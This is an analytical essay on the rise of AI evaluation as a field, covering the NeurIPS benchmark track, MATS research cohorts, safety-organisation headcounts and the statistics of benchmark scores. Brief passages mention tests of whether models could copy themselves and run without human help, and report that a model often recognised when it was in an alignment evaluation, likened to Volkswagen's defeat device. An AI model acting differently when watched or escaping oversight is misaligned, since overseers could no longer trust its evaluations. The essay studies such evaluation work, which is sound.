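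One could study this directly by taking new PhDs who each have one first-author NeurIPS paper and comparing where those with a main-track paper and those with a benchmark-track paper found jobs. The move to joint proceedings would help, because candidates from just before and just after it did similar work under different labels.

### What authors and reviewers said in 2025

After the 2025 decisions, NeurIPS sent authors and reviewers an anonymous survey, and 851 authors and 155 reviewers answered. Among the authors, 58% agreed that the new hosting and documentation requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect, and 25% thought review quality needed to improve. This last group's complaints included reviewers who took little part in the discussion, reviews that relied on AI-generated feedback, and too much emphasis on new methods over real-world impact.

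Rogers and Augenstein would have recognised the last complaint in 2020. It is more telling here because the founders set up the track specifically to free benchmark papers from rules made for algorithms, yet four years later some authors still felt that reviewers wanted an algorithm.

It is unclear how many people felt this way, because NeurIPS listed the complaint without a count and the survey was voluntary. The 155 reviewers who responded were under 6% of the track's 2,680. Among authors, those with a grievance or those with accepted papers may have been more likely to reply. The survey shows that the complaint persisted after the track was created, but not whether it became less common.

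The effort to match the main track may even have encouraged it. In 2025 the chairs recruited reviewers together with the main track and adopted most of its procedures. That probably helped with the inexperience Vanschoren had complained about, but it could also have brought in reviewers used to judging methods. NeurIPS's criteria had included originality and novelty since 2021, so reviewers who asked what was new were following instructions. The chairs also admitted that they still needed to explain better what impact and scientific relevance meant for a dataset.

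*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS main track's account of the same year, is more cautious about aligning the tracks' processes. It argues that each track is unique and shouldn't adopt exactly the same ones. The two sets of chairs were solving different problems. People may suspect that a track is easier if its rules are too different, but rules that are too similar bring back the kind of review the track was meant to replace.

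### Mostly new tests

In 2025, 84% of the track's accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. The founders' rough figures for 2021 were 55% for new datasets, 20% for benchmarks and 25% for both, so about 80% introduced a dataset. The track grew several times larger over those four years, but the share of papers introducing datasets stayed about the same.

From 2021, the track invited audits of existing datasets and papers identifying significant problems with them. *Updates on the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, by Vanschoren, Xenochristou and Yeung, lists 63 papers accepted in the first round. One, by Northcutt and colleagues, showed that widespread label errors in test sets can make benchmark results unstable. Judging by their titles, only about four of the 63 mainly examined existing datasets.

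This suggests that the track rewarded making tests more than checking them. But a paper with a new dataset may also validate it carefully, and nobody has published how many audits researchers submitted. If reviewers accepted most of the audits they saw, there were few audits because few researchers chose to work on them.

The chairs' account of reviewing in 2025 gives a reason why checking might bring little credit there. They found that reviewers' scores were higher and closer together than in the main track, and suggested that this was partly because a dataset is less often "technically incorrect" than a method. I would say instead that a dataset's mistakes are harder to see. A reviewer can find an error in a proof by reading the paper, but has to go through a benchmark itself to find wrong answers in it. Eleven percent of the reviewers surveyed said they had judged only the papers, without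 looking at the datasets directly.

To separate papers with similar scores, the chairs asked senior area chairs, who oversee groups of reviewers, to rank the papers they were responsible for. The senior area chairs had to make a detailed case for any paper that scored below the track's average of 4.25. This could help a useful dataset for a small field get accepted even if reviewers had found it dull, but it would do little to catch flaws that reviewers had missed in a popular benchmark.

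Yet research on evaluation could win the track's highest honours. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* won one of its two prizes in 2021 without introducing a new test. According to Analytics India Magazine's *The two papers awarded under Benchmarks & Datasets track at NeurIPS 2021*, the paper studied how researchers used datasets between 2015 and 2020 and found that they were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, many from a small number of elite institutions.

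In 2023, NeurIPS named *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, one of its two outstanding main-track papers. Other researchers had reported that large models suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lack. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps often come from the choice of score. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and earns credit only when the whole answer is right, its expected score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, which looks like a sudden leap. Counting correct digits would show steady progress. Schaeffer and colleagues built a mathematical model of this effect, tested its predictions on GPT-3 models, and re-examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, an existing benchmark.

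This is validation work, and it won a top prize at the field's largest conference without needing a separate track. But it also overturned a well-known claim about AI, an advantage most validation lacks. Finding that 6% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and that correcting them barely changes the ranking of models, is useful too, but the result isn't surprising.

### Does a separate track help or hurt?

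ICML and ICLR, the other two large general machine learning conferences, review dataset and benchmark papers alongside other submissions. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) found that they accept relatively few such papers and ask for no special checklist or documentation for them. According to his slides, Vanschoren was in talks with ICML about spreading the NeurIPS approach.

The numbers at ICML and ICLR may be small because benchmark papers need their own rules to get published, or because researchers send these papers to NeurIPS as the most welcoming venue. In the second case, the track mostly moved papers between conferences. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting benchmark papers at all the main venues before and after 2021.

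Language research has a longer tradition of publishing datasets. LREC is an entire conference for language resources and evaluation, although *Datasheets Aren't Enough* notes that it had not made structured documentation compulsory, whereas NeurIPS had by 2025. The general language conferences also take resource papers, which have a subject area within the ordinary review process, roughly as critics of a separate track would want. But reviewers in this field provoked Rogers and Augenstein's complaint, so putting all papers through one process evidently doesn't make reviewers value them equally.

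Software engineering has also tried a separate track. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) studied the data papers of MSR, a conference on mining software repositories. The track had gotten researchers to publish data, but other studies used the data less than one might have hoped. The paper recommended a higher bar for acceptance, a prize for the most influential data paper, and rewards for improving existing collections instead of building similar ones from scratch. NeurIPS also raised the bar for its track, but 84% of the accepted papers offered new datasets, so the last recommendation seems just as relevant there.

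There is a fairly strong case that the NeurIPS track gave researchers credit they would not otherwise have received. The conference accepted about fourteen dataset and benchmark papers in 2020, and the track alone accepted 174 in 2021. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the track also took simulators, software and studies of how people use data. Even so, hundreds of researchers gained a NeurIPS paper for work that would probably not have earned them one before.

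The main evidence that the track marked the work as lesser is its label and the organisers' worries. If researchers saw the track as second-class, those with a choice should have sent their best papers to the main track, which remained open to datasets and benchmarks, as NeurIPS confirmed again for 2024. One example that fits is ProcTHOR, a system that generates simulated environments for training AI agents. It won a main-track prize in 2022, although the other track also covered such generators. But its developers may have chosen the main track because they also had impressive results from training agents.

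The track probably did more good than harm to the standing of people who build tests, but it did not end the complaints. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) still described data work as undervalued and often treated as an "engineering exercise", and listed the track among recent attempts to change that. The paper argued for better recognition of datasets, so it is not a neutral source, but it appeared three years after the track began. NeurIPS kept the track in 2026 under a new name, Evaluations and Datasets.

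It is harder to establish whether the track drew researchers into benchmark work. The first round's deadline was in early June 2021, and a large dataset can take longer to build than that allowed, so many of the first 484 submissions must have come from people already doing this work. The later growth could include newcomers, established benchmark makers publishing more, and researchers who built one test between papers about methods. Telling these groups apart would require following individual authors to see how many published a first benchmark in the track and then made or checked another.

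## 2022 to 2024: evaluation enters AI safety while interpretability draws newcomers

While NeurIPS was working out how to review benchmark papers, a few new organisations began paying people to test AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley non-profit known for alignment theory, started a team called ARC Evals under Beth Barnes. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early versions of GPT-4 and Claude to test before release. The team examined whether the models could acquire money, copy themselves to other computers and keep running without human help. At the end of 2023 it became independent and took the name METR.

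Apollo Research opened in London in 2023, mainly to find out whether models would deceive the people using them. The same year, the British government set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests models from the leading companies.

Conference reviewers look for novelty, but a government or company worried about a model mostly needs to know what the model can do. An old test is good enough if it gives a reliable answer. In principle, people could now build a career on capability evaluation without getting a paper accepted for every test.

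If a lack of jobs had been keeping people out of evaluation, newcomers should have moved into it once the jobs appeared. The best record of what newcomers did in these years comes from MATS, a Berkeley programme that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced researchers for two or three months. MATS had about sixty participants at a time and estimated that the field had roughly 500 technical researchers, so the programme was large enough to affect the field as a whole.

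### What MATS scholars worked on

In summer 2023, about a third of MATS participants' final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, and about a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). A demonstration shows that a model can do something worrying, without necessarily measuring how well or how often. Six months later, interpretability made up 44% of participants' research, and evaluations and demonstrations made up 18%. MATS planned a more even split for summer 2024.

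| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Interpretability | Evaluations and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023, final projects | 60 | 15 | about 20%, mechanistic only | about 33% |
| Winter 2023–24, scholar research | 63 | 23 | 44% | 18% |
| Summer 2024, planned research | about 90 | about 40 | 35% | 17% |

Newcomers seem to have turned away from evaluation just as it became a profession. However, interpretability's share rose partly because the summer 2023 figure covers only mechanistic interpretability, while the winter 2023-24 figure covers all interpretability. The share also depends on what MATS counted. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 52% of that winter's final presentations featured interpretability, eight percentage points more than its share of scholar research.

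The fall in evaluation is harder to explain by definitions, but it involves few people. If each scholar had one project, the number working on evaluation fell from 20 of 60 (a third) to about 11 of 63 (18%), a drop of about nine people. If the scholars had all picked their topics independently, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. They did not pick independently, which makes a large swing more likely.

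### MATS chose the mentors first

MATS selects mentors, decides how many scholars each may take, and lets the mentors choose among the applicants. In summer 2023, only about a quarter of scholars said they had total control over their research direction. Another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one, and the rest were in between. The research topics therefore depended heavily on who was mentoring.

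Nine of the 15 mentors from the summer 2023 cohort were not on the winter list, and 17 of the 23 winter mentors had not mentored that summer. Owain Evans, whose work with MATS included capability evaluations, left, and Francis Rhys Ward, who also worked on them, joined.

A single popular mentor could change a field's share of scholars. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher known for mechanistic interpretability, took ten scholars that winter. If all ten worked on interpretability, they made up more than a third of the roughly 28 scholars in that field, and without them its share would have been about 34% instead of 44%.

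The change of mentors explains the swing better than prestige does. For prestige to explain it, researchers' opinion of evaluation would have to have fallen sharply in half a year. Evaluation's standing was more likely rising, since the British government opened its institute and METR became independent in those same months.

Low esteem for evaluation in earlier years could still have left few senior evaluators to teach anyone in 2023. But the evaluation organisations were also new, and their senior staff were presumably busy building them. In the winter survey by Rocket and colleagues, 95% of mentors said that time spent on one more scholar would have come out of the time for their own projects.

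MATS listed reducing interpretability's "dominance" among the changes it wanted to make. Its plan for summer 2024 cut interpretability's share by nine percentage points and evaluation's by one, and raised the share for oversight and control by ten, from 17% to 27%. Oversight means supervising models whose work is hard for people to check. Control means limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do. MATS said it based the plan on the mentors available and its own research priorities.

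Because the programme was growing, a smaller share could still mean more people. MATS supported about 90 scholars in summer 2024, and 17% of 90 is about 15, four more than in the winter. By the same arithmetic, interpretability would have grown from about 28 scholars to about 31.

### What applicants wanted

MATS also recorded the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Interpretability was the most popular field in both groups. MATS's choice of mentors can't fully explain this, since the applicants stated their interests before any mentor had accepted them.

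Applicants knew who had mentored before, though. Someone who wanted to learn interpretability had good reason to apply to MATS, where Nanda taught it, while someone who wanted to test models might have applied to METR. Applicants' interests are therefore better evidence of what people wanted from MATS than of what newcomers in general admired. They also don't show whether popular mentors attracted the students or enthusiastic students later became the mentors.

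MATS staff also had the impression that most of the winter scholars thought well of careers at evaluation organisations or government institutes, but preferred to continue the research they had already started. This suggests that a scholar's first project may influence their career choice more than any low opinion of evaluation does. If so, a programme that gives 44% of its places to interpretability one winter will affect who applies for interpretability jobs for years afterwards.

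MATS does not seem to have published a comparable split by topic for its 2025 cohorts. Later data come from the applications for summer 2026. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports 2,210 applicants, up from 878 three cohorts earlier.

Applicants who passed the first two rounds of screening could apply to streams, each run by one mentor or a small group. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) grouped most of the experimental research streams into families. It found that 699 people had applied to at least one of 11 streams on dangerous capability evaluations, 627 to at least one of 13 on control and oversight, and 604 to at least one of 8 on interpretability. Many people are counted in more than one total.

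Evaluation had the most applicants, but it also had more streams than interpretability. Evaluation had about 64 applicants per stream, interpretability 76, and control and oversight 48. These ratios are rough, because someone who applied to three streams in a family counts once. The interpretability total also leaves out Nanda, who selects his own scholars and, according to MATS, has now worked with about 60 of them. The evaluation total includes streams on biological risk and on making models robust to attack. Interpretability was probably still more popular for each place on offer.

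In 2026, MATS's evaluation streams put only 60 of their 699 applicants (8.6%) on a ranked list, and not everyone on a list got an offer. Interpretability streams listed 41 of 604 (6.8%). By then, the number of places with mentors was the main limit on how many people MATS could train in evaluation. It is less clear whether this was already true in 2023, when 461 people applied to the whole programme and one mentor found nobody who met their standards.

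The 2026 analysis also looked at what mentors wanted. Automated graders had scored applicants on research skills, machine learning engineering, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills. For each family, MATS then fitted a logistic regression, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b₅z₅,

where p is the probability that at least one stream ranks the applicant, each z is one of the five scores in standard deviations from the average, and each b is the weight on that score. For interpretability the weight on mathematics was 1.16. An applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics, and equal in everything else, therefore had e^1.16, or about 3.2, times the odds of being ranked. For evaluation the weight was −0.11, which is close to no effect.

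The scores also predicted the choices of interpretability mentors much better than those of evaluation mentors. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant, the model for interpretability rated the ranked one higher 84% of the time, compared with 67% for the evaluation model. Evaluation mentors seem to have been looking for something the scores largely didn't measure.

This suggests a reason other than prestige for choosing interpretability. A newcomer with a mathematics degree had better chances there and would probably have been more useful there too. But the regression for interpretability used only 325 applicants, of whom at most 41 were ranked. The write-up also contradicts itself in places. According to the summary, control and oversight mentors strongly disfavoured mathematics, but a table shows a slight preference for it. MATS (2026) cautions against reading too much into results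 from a single cohort.

### Why people liked interpretability

Researchers who discuss why interpretability is popular most often mention its well-scoped projects and quick feedback. A newcomer can take a small open model, form a hypothesis about which parts produce a behaviour, switch those parts off, and see the same day whether the behaviour disappears. Others say the field is easy to explain to academics and less strange than most alignment research, since it doesn't require years of thinking about superhuman machines first.

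This explains well why newcomers preferred interpretability to alignment theory, but it is less convincing as a reason they preferred it to evaluation, because many evaluations give quick results too. The difference may be that an interpretability researcher who finds an interesting mechanism already has something to write about, while an evaluator whose model gets a low score still has to find out whether to trust the score.

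Interpretability also gave newcomers a better way into the field. Nanda admitted 30 people to a month of online training before the winter 2023–24 programme. They watched him do research live, read the main papers together and discussed topics including whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. They then spent two weeks on a research project in pairs, and he chose his ten scholars mainly on the results. Another 15 people followed the training without a stipend. MATS gave its other scholars a series of discussions on AI safety strategy. It also held a workshop that covered evaluating language models, but this was much less preparation than a month of practice.

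Such training is itself a reason to choose a field. A beginner who has read the standard papers and done a trial project knows what the work is like and has met people who do it. The figures could therefore make interpretability look more prestigious than evaluation even if newcomers had no opinion about which was more admirable.

The need to publish probably mattered as well. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% of scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment, and after the winter programme more than 60% did. These scholars had a reason to prefer projects that could become a paper in a few months. Winter mentors thought that 77% of the scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference. This incentive doesn't obviously favour interpretability over all evaluation work, since by then a small benchmark could be submitted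 to the NeurIPS track. But it does discourage slower evaluation work, such as timing skilled people on hundreds of tasks.

Some critics suspect a more commercial motive. They argue that interpretability teaches the skills of an ordinary machine learning engineer, so people can enter it knowing that well-paid jobs are available if safety research doesn't work out. The laboratories also know how to judge such work when they hire. Others accept that these job prospects may attract some students but doubt that commercial motives explain why laboratories fund the research. One argued that interpretability would be an odd commercial investment because it had not yet done much to make models more capable.

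Only 3.7% of the former scholars MATS surveyed were working on making AI more capable. This is evidence against the idea that many used interpretability to get into ordinary AI jobs, although having that option could still have made interpretability feel like a safer choice. The figure covers scholars from every field, not just interpretability, and people who had left safety research may have been less likely to respond.

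Interpretability also appeals to newcomers because the subject is interesting. In an essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that understanding models' internals could help scientists learn from the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins. He also thinks that our inability to see inside models makes it harder to judge whether they are, or might become, sentient. Scoring a model's capabilities is less appealing than the chance to explain how a mind works, or whether something is a mind. But Amodei's company has a large interpretability team, so his essay is better evidence of how an employer presents the field than of why students choose it.

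Descriptions of evaluation work tend to be more modest. In the MATS mentor profile *Megan Kinniment*, the METR researcher says she likes prototyping new kinds of evaluations and thinks it healthy to read transcripts of what models did. She wants to provide good evidence so that people can make sensible decisions about AI. Another mentor in the 2026 programme, who offers projects on building benchmarks, asks for people willing to work very hard on problems that others find boring. That mentor evidently values the work but expects most people to dislike it because it is tedious, not because it lacks prestige.

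Funders influenced these choices too. According to Rocket and colleagues, a MATS programme's funding depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors. Funders also affected who stayed in the field, because MATS treated an outside grant as important evidence when deciding which scholars could continue for several more months. A few people's research taste could therefore spread to many newcomers. One critic of the winter programme complained that grants favoured the kind of research AI companies do. Since companies do both interpretability and evaluation, that preference alone wouldn't explain why one drew more scholars than the other.

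Of these explanations, training and mentors have the most evidence, because the MATS figures change with them. Interest in the subject probably matters a great deal to individuals, but nobody seems to have asked newcomers how it compares with their other reasons. Esteem could also be part of several of these explanations, since students may find a subject exciting partly because people they admire are excited about it.

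### Where safety researchers worked in 2025

Two years after the first evaluation organisations opened, they employed almost as many people as interpretability groups. A headcount from September 2025 covers 70 technical AI safety organisations with roughly 600 full-time staff, each organisation listed under one category. Its entries add up to 122 people in interpretability and 100 in evaluations. The evaluators worked at three organisations (50 at the UK institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo), while the interpretability researchers worked at ten.

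The count assigns each organisation to only one category, which distorts these totals. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are in interpretability, though the company's safety staff also work on evaluations and much else. Moving 11 of them would make the two fields equal. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are under "miscellaneous", although they included a mechanistic interpretability team. Apollo did some interpretability research as well as evaluations.

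The numbers for each organisation are also guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One organisation appears twice. An employee of an academic centre listed with ten people thought the real figure was about 18. The count covers AI safety organisations, so it leaves out most of the academics and company researchers who publish in the NeurIPS benchmark track.

Even so, given this count, it is hard to argue that people who cared about AI safety shunned evaluation. In winter 2023–24, MATS scholars working on interpretability outnumbered those working on evaluations and demonstrations by more than two to one, yet by 2025 the two fields had similar numbers of staff. The UK institute accounts for half of the evaluators, so much of this growth came from one government's spending. Whether employers could find all the people they wanted is a separate question that depends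 on vacancies and pay.

The small number of evaluation employers may have affected newcomers' choices. An evaluator rejected by METR, Apollo and the UK AI Safety Institute had few other places to do evaluation work within AI safety, while an interpretability researcher could apply to ten organisations, including university groups and start-ups.

### Did theory rank above experiments?

Much of what insiders report suggests that alignment theorists do not look down on people who run tests. In this respect, AI safety seems to differ from mathematics, where Schlenker found the abstract subjects near the top in prestige.

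Agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field, is the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals, reason about the world and act on its conclusions. The 2025 headcount lists 18 people in it, but ten of them were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose technical research is listed as having closed in 2024. Without those ten, there are eight people in agent foundations and four doing other theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center, compared with about 100 evaluators.

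One researcher said that interpretability appeals to the heads of AI laboratories far more than "weird philosophy" but far less than RLHF, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Another insider thought that people working on interpretability or on making models obedient were much more likely to have money, confidence and a sense of belonging to a growing movement than people doing careful philosophy and mathematics. Both were arguing for a position and had not surveyed anyone.

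Newcomers who wanted to do theory also had trouble finding mentors. One MATS applicant without programming skills, who hoped to spend the programme thinking and writing about intelligence, found that most mentors wanted to test specific hypotheses. MATS says the largest track in its 2026 programme is for experimental work, which includes both evaluations and interpretability. In 2023 MATS stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, though the programme still has a theory track.

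Researchers disagreed about whether interpretability's popularity was good. One said that, apart from work on how AI might cause harm, nearly all conceptual work was doomed unless it came with experiments or proofs. Another thought that anyone who could do both interpretability and conceptual work well should choose conceptual work. Several compared the popularity of interpretability to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, and wanted more people to work on vaguer problems where progress was slow.

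That last group evidently admired theorists, so the small number of theorists doesn't show that their field was held in low esteem. But in AI safety this admiration brought few jobs or mentors. A student deciding between theory and evaluation in 2024 would have found more of both in evaluation, so career incentives favoured testing models even if some researchers thought theory was more admirable.

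## From 2024: is evaluation engineering or science?

Several of the new evaluation jobs were for software developers. This makes it easy to think of evaluation as engineering, which uses known methods to get something working, and to think that researchers elsewhere make the discoveries. People who see it this way can agree that the tests are necessary but still give those who build them less credit than they give theorists or interpretability researchers.

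### The visible part of the work

Job advertisements describe the part of evaluation that outsiders can see. *METR is hiring* advertised for engineers to work on a platform that runs about a hundred AI agents at once, each in its own isolated software environment. *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals* advertised for an "Evals Engineer" to test models from the major laboratories every couple of weeks, and for software engineers to do jobs it called "less public-facing" than research but core to Apollo's work. People in such jobs have fewer chances to build a public reputation, even if their colleagues respect them just as much.

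Mechanize, a company that builds tasks for AI laboratories, compares a task to a take-home test for job applicants. Each task has a prompt, enough time and space for the model to build a complex solution, and a grader or rubric that turns the result into a number. Laboratories use these tasks both to train models and to measure them, and the code may look the same either way. For training, a task is good if models get better by practising on it. For measurement, somebody also has to argue that success on the task predicts something outside it, and little of that argument appears in the code.

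Few people seem to have said in public that evaluation is mere engineering. *AI Evals is boring* comes closest to a first-hand admission. Its author recalls telling a friend in the field that evaluation "sounds boring", and thinking that their own job, building AI products at a startup, was "way cooler". But the friend's work was testing commercial products, the subtitle ("Or ... is it?") hints at a change of mind, and boring work can still be good science. Most of the other evidence comes from evaluators describing what they think their colleagues believe, like the benchmark developer who put it as "How hard can it be?" People rarely publish a low opinion of their colleagues' work, so the shortage of such statements doesn't show that the opinion is rare.

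One alignment researcher classes work as engineering if people already know which quantity they are trying to predict, and as science if they don't. By this standard, running an established test on a new model is engineering, and working out what to test is science. Most evaluation teams have to do both.

### What a score of 60% can mean

Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 tasks, so its score is 60%. If the tasks are an independent random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, the standard error of the score is

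√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 percentage points, in each direction. The model's success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%.

But tasks are often related. Writing a new hacking exercise takes time, so an evaluator might write 40 of them and make five versions of each. A model that spots the trick in one version will often spot it in the others. Suppose results within a family of five have a correlation of 0.5. For families of m tasks with correlation ρ, the variance of the score increases by a factor of

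1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

The standard error therefore grows by a factor of √3 to 0.06, and the interval widens to about 12 points either way. The 200 tasks contain as much information as about 67 independent ones. The reported result would be 60% on 200 tasks in both cases.

The graders can also be wrong. Suppose a tenth of the tasks reject every correct answer, and these tasks are as hard as the rest. A model that can solve 60% of the tasks will then score 0.9 × 60% = 54%. Adding more tasks of the same quality would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong score. With 2,000 independent tasks, the interval around 54% would be about 2 points either way, which excludes the true figure. Audits in 2026 found higher error rates than this in some well-known benchmarks.

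These calculations aren't hard, but noticing that the tasks come in families, estimating the correlation and finding the twenty broken graders are. To find the broken graders, somebody has to read the model's failed attempts and work out whether the model or the grader made the mistake. A team that did all this would report 60%, give or take 12 points, while a careless team would report 54%, give or take 7. The careful team's work is better, but its result looks less precise to anyone who doesn't know why the margin is wider.

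El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that the systems used to run evaluations can introduce failures that nobody notices. For example, if an engineer sets too short a time limit, the model's score falls and the model seems to lack ability. Building the platform and interpreting the score are therefore harder to separate than one would expect from the job titles.

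### The same model with different help

The intervals above also assume that the model performed as well as it could under suitable conditions. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) collected evidence that small choices can greatly affect results. In one study, subtle changes to prompt formatting shifted the performance of open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic found that replacing (A) with (1) or [A] in the answer options, or adding a space, could change accuracy by about five points.

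Such choices can change which model scores higher. In late 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra set a record on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using a new prompting technique. But OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini Ultra when both used an older technique, which takes 32 answers and picks the most common. Days later, Microsoft narrowly beat Google's record with another prompting technique.

A model's tools can also change its score. Suppose the model from the 200-task example solves 60% of the tasks with a standard harness (the software that connects a model to the tasks) and 95% with one that its developer built to suit it.

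That difference of 35 points would be five times the 7-point margin, and no interval calculated from the first run alone would reveal it. The 60% score is fairer for comparing models, provided the others also use the standard harness. An inability argument would need the higher score, which is closer to what the model can do when people try hard to help it. An engineer can produce either score, but someone still has to decide which is appropriate for the question being asked.

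### Apollo's call for a science of evaluations

Apollo Research published its essay in January 2024 because it thought people were relying on evaluations more than the methods justified. Companies had started writing policies that tied safety decisions to test results, and future laws might do the same. If a result stopped a company from releasing a model, the company could lose a lot of money and might challenge the result in court. Apollo thought evaluations could not yet withstand such a challenge, and called them "much more an art than a science".

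The essay uses aviation to describe three stages in how a field matures. In the first stage, there are few agreed practices and people try out different procedures, much as early aviators were mostly trying to get planes to fly reliably. In the second, companies, academics and officials informally agree on good practice. Apollo compares this with aviation between about 1920 and 1950, when the United States passed the Air Commerce Act and countries set up an international aviation body. In the third, which Apollo says aviation reached after about 1960, the field has formal standards, statistical estimates of confidence, and clear consequences for each result, so lawmakers can rely on it. Apollo considered tests of dangerous capabilities very young, but thought that researchers who audit systems for bias had got further.

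According to Apollo, evaluators in a mature field could say exactly what a test measures and how much of the range of possible inputs it covers. Repeated tests would give consistent results, and evaluators could predict how future systems would behave. They might also be able to guarantee that a bad outcome will happen less than once in 10,000 uses. Evaluators could establish almost none of this from the interval in the 200-task example.

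Apollo also suggested measuring how much computing power it takes to bring out a behaviour with the best available method. Evaluators who couldn't get a model to do something harmful could then report how much computing power they had used trying, which others could compare. This would make inability arguments more informative, but someone could still discover a method that needs less soon afterwards.

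Some readers doubted the comparison with aviation. An aircraft maker needs to show that a plane can safely fly a certain distance, whereas Apollo wanted to know the most a model could ever do. Aircraft makers can also forbid flying in conditions they haven't tested, while people use language models in far more varied ways. Both differences suggest that evaluation will be harder to turn into routine engineering than aircraft testing was. One of the essay's authors replied that people will treat clean test results as evidence of safety even if the testers tell them not to, so evaluators can't avoid asking what a model is unable to do.

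Another reader thought that a modest amount of fine-tuning would remove most of the sensitivity to prompts. An author replied that the field had not yet established this kind of rule. The exchange shows the difference between knowing a technique and having a science, since evaluators could use fine-tuning for years without knowing how much of the sensitivity it removes.

A third criticism was that Apollo put too much emphasis on building a field with standards and too little on prediction, which the critic considered the guiding aim of science. Apollo's later *An opinionated evals reading list* includes work closer to that aim. One compiler's pick for the most exciting "science of evals" paper explains models' scores on many benchmarks by a few underlying abilities, then uses these to predict the scores of larger models in the same family. The list also recommends a paper with new methods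 for estimating an AI agent's chance of success at a task, but notes that a follow-up study involving Apollo found the methods poorly calibrated, meaning that agents did not reliably succeed at about 20% of the tasks where their estimated chance was 20%. Testing a method this way is validation in the strict sense, and it stops others from trusting a method that doesn't work yet.

Seven weeks after Apollo's essay, Gal (2024) separately called for a science of evaluations in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, which begins with Volkswagen. In 2015 American regulators found that the company's cars switched to a cleaner mode during laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Even perfectly working laboratory instruments would have led to a false conclusion about how the cars behaved on the road. Models raise a similar problem if they recognise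 tests, and Apollo reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation.

### Reinventing the wheel

The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, an issue of a monthly newsletter, supported Apollo's overall message but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". It complained that Apollo's call overlooked an older literature on evaluation.

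This is only partly fair to Apollo, which acknowledged earlier bias audits and benchmarks as old as CIFAR-10. But nearly all its examples of work towards a science of evaluations were recent papers about language models, though it said the list was not exhaustive. It drew lessons from aviation and physics but did not mention educational testing, where people have spent decades studying how to write exam questions and how far to trust the marks. One of its open questions was whether information about a test might leak to the system taking it. Pallett had described a version of this problem in DARPA's 1987 speech test.

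Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, describe the same problem across evaluation as a whole. The field has attracted people from many disciplines, who often work in isolation, use conflicting terms and overlook each other's contributions. Researchers tracing the history of these debates in language processing likewise found that recent work rarely cites the earlier debates. This can happen without anyone looking down on anyone else. For example, someone who came to evaluation through AI safety and searches for "elicitation" will not find a paper that discusses the same thing under another name.

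Neglecting the older work still affects who gets credit. Citations are the main public reward for a paper on methods, and its author loses them when newcomers solve the problem again under a new name. The newcomers may then get credit for opening up the subject. The neglect could also strengthen the "mere engineering" view. If people who join a field don't know it has a body of theory, outsiders are even less likely to know, and they will reasonably conclude that evaluators mostly write graders.

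Evaluation researchers seem to be adopting the older ideas. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a growing body of work on the people and AI systems that grade models' answers. Researchers estimate how reliable these judges are and audit them with methods like those of psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities and traits. Their use of such methods doesn't establish whether they cite psychometricians.

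### What makes an evaluation succeed

In *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei describes how credit works among people who build large models. He has received credit for both tests and methods. He made two fairly popular benchmarks and led the work on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

Wei calls an evaluation successful if breakthrough papers use it and the community trusts it. He observes that each of the best-known evaluations became popular when a big paper claimed a victory on it. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, became popular through chain-of-thought prompting, and ImageNet through deep learning.

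Wei thinks it is easier to ruin an evaluation than to make a good one, and lists the usual mistakes. Some make the measurement worse, such as using too few examples, which makes scores fluctuate between versions of the same model. He recommends at least 1,000. With that many independent tasks and a score of 60%, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3 points either way. Writing a thousand exam questions is feasible, but building a thousand tasks like Mechanize's, each similar to a take-home project, would be a huge undertaking. Tests of the most worrying abilities may therefore stay noisier than the ones Wei has in mind.

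Users do abandon benchmarks when they notice errors in them. Wei used the Natural Questions benchmark for a long time but dropped it after GPT-4 came out, because when the model disagreed with the official answer, the official answer was more likely to be wrong. Checking answers carefully can therefore benefit an evaluator, though perhaps only years later, when models are good enough to reveal the errors in other benchmarks.

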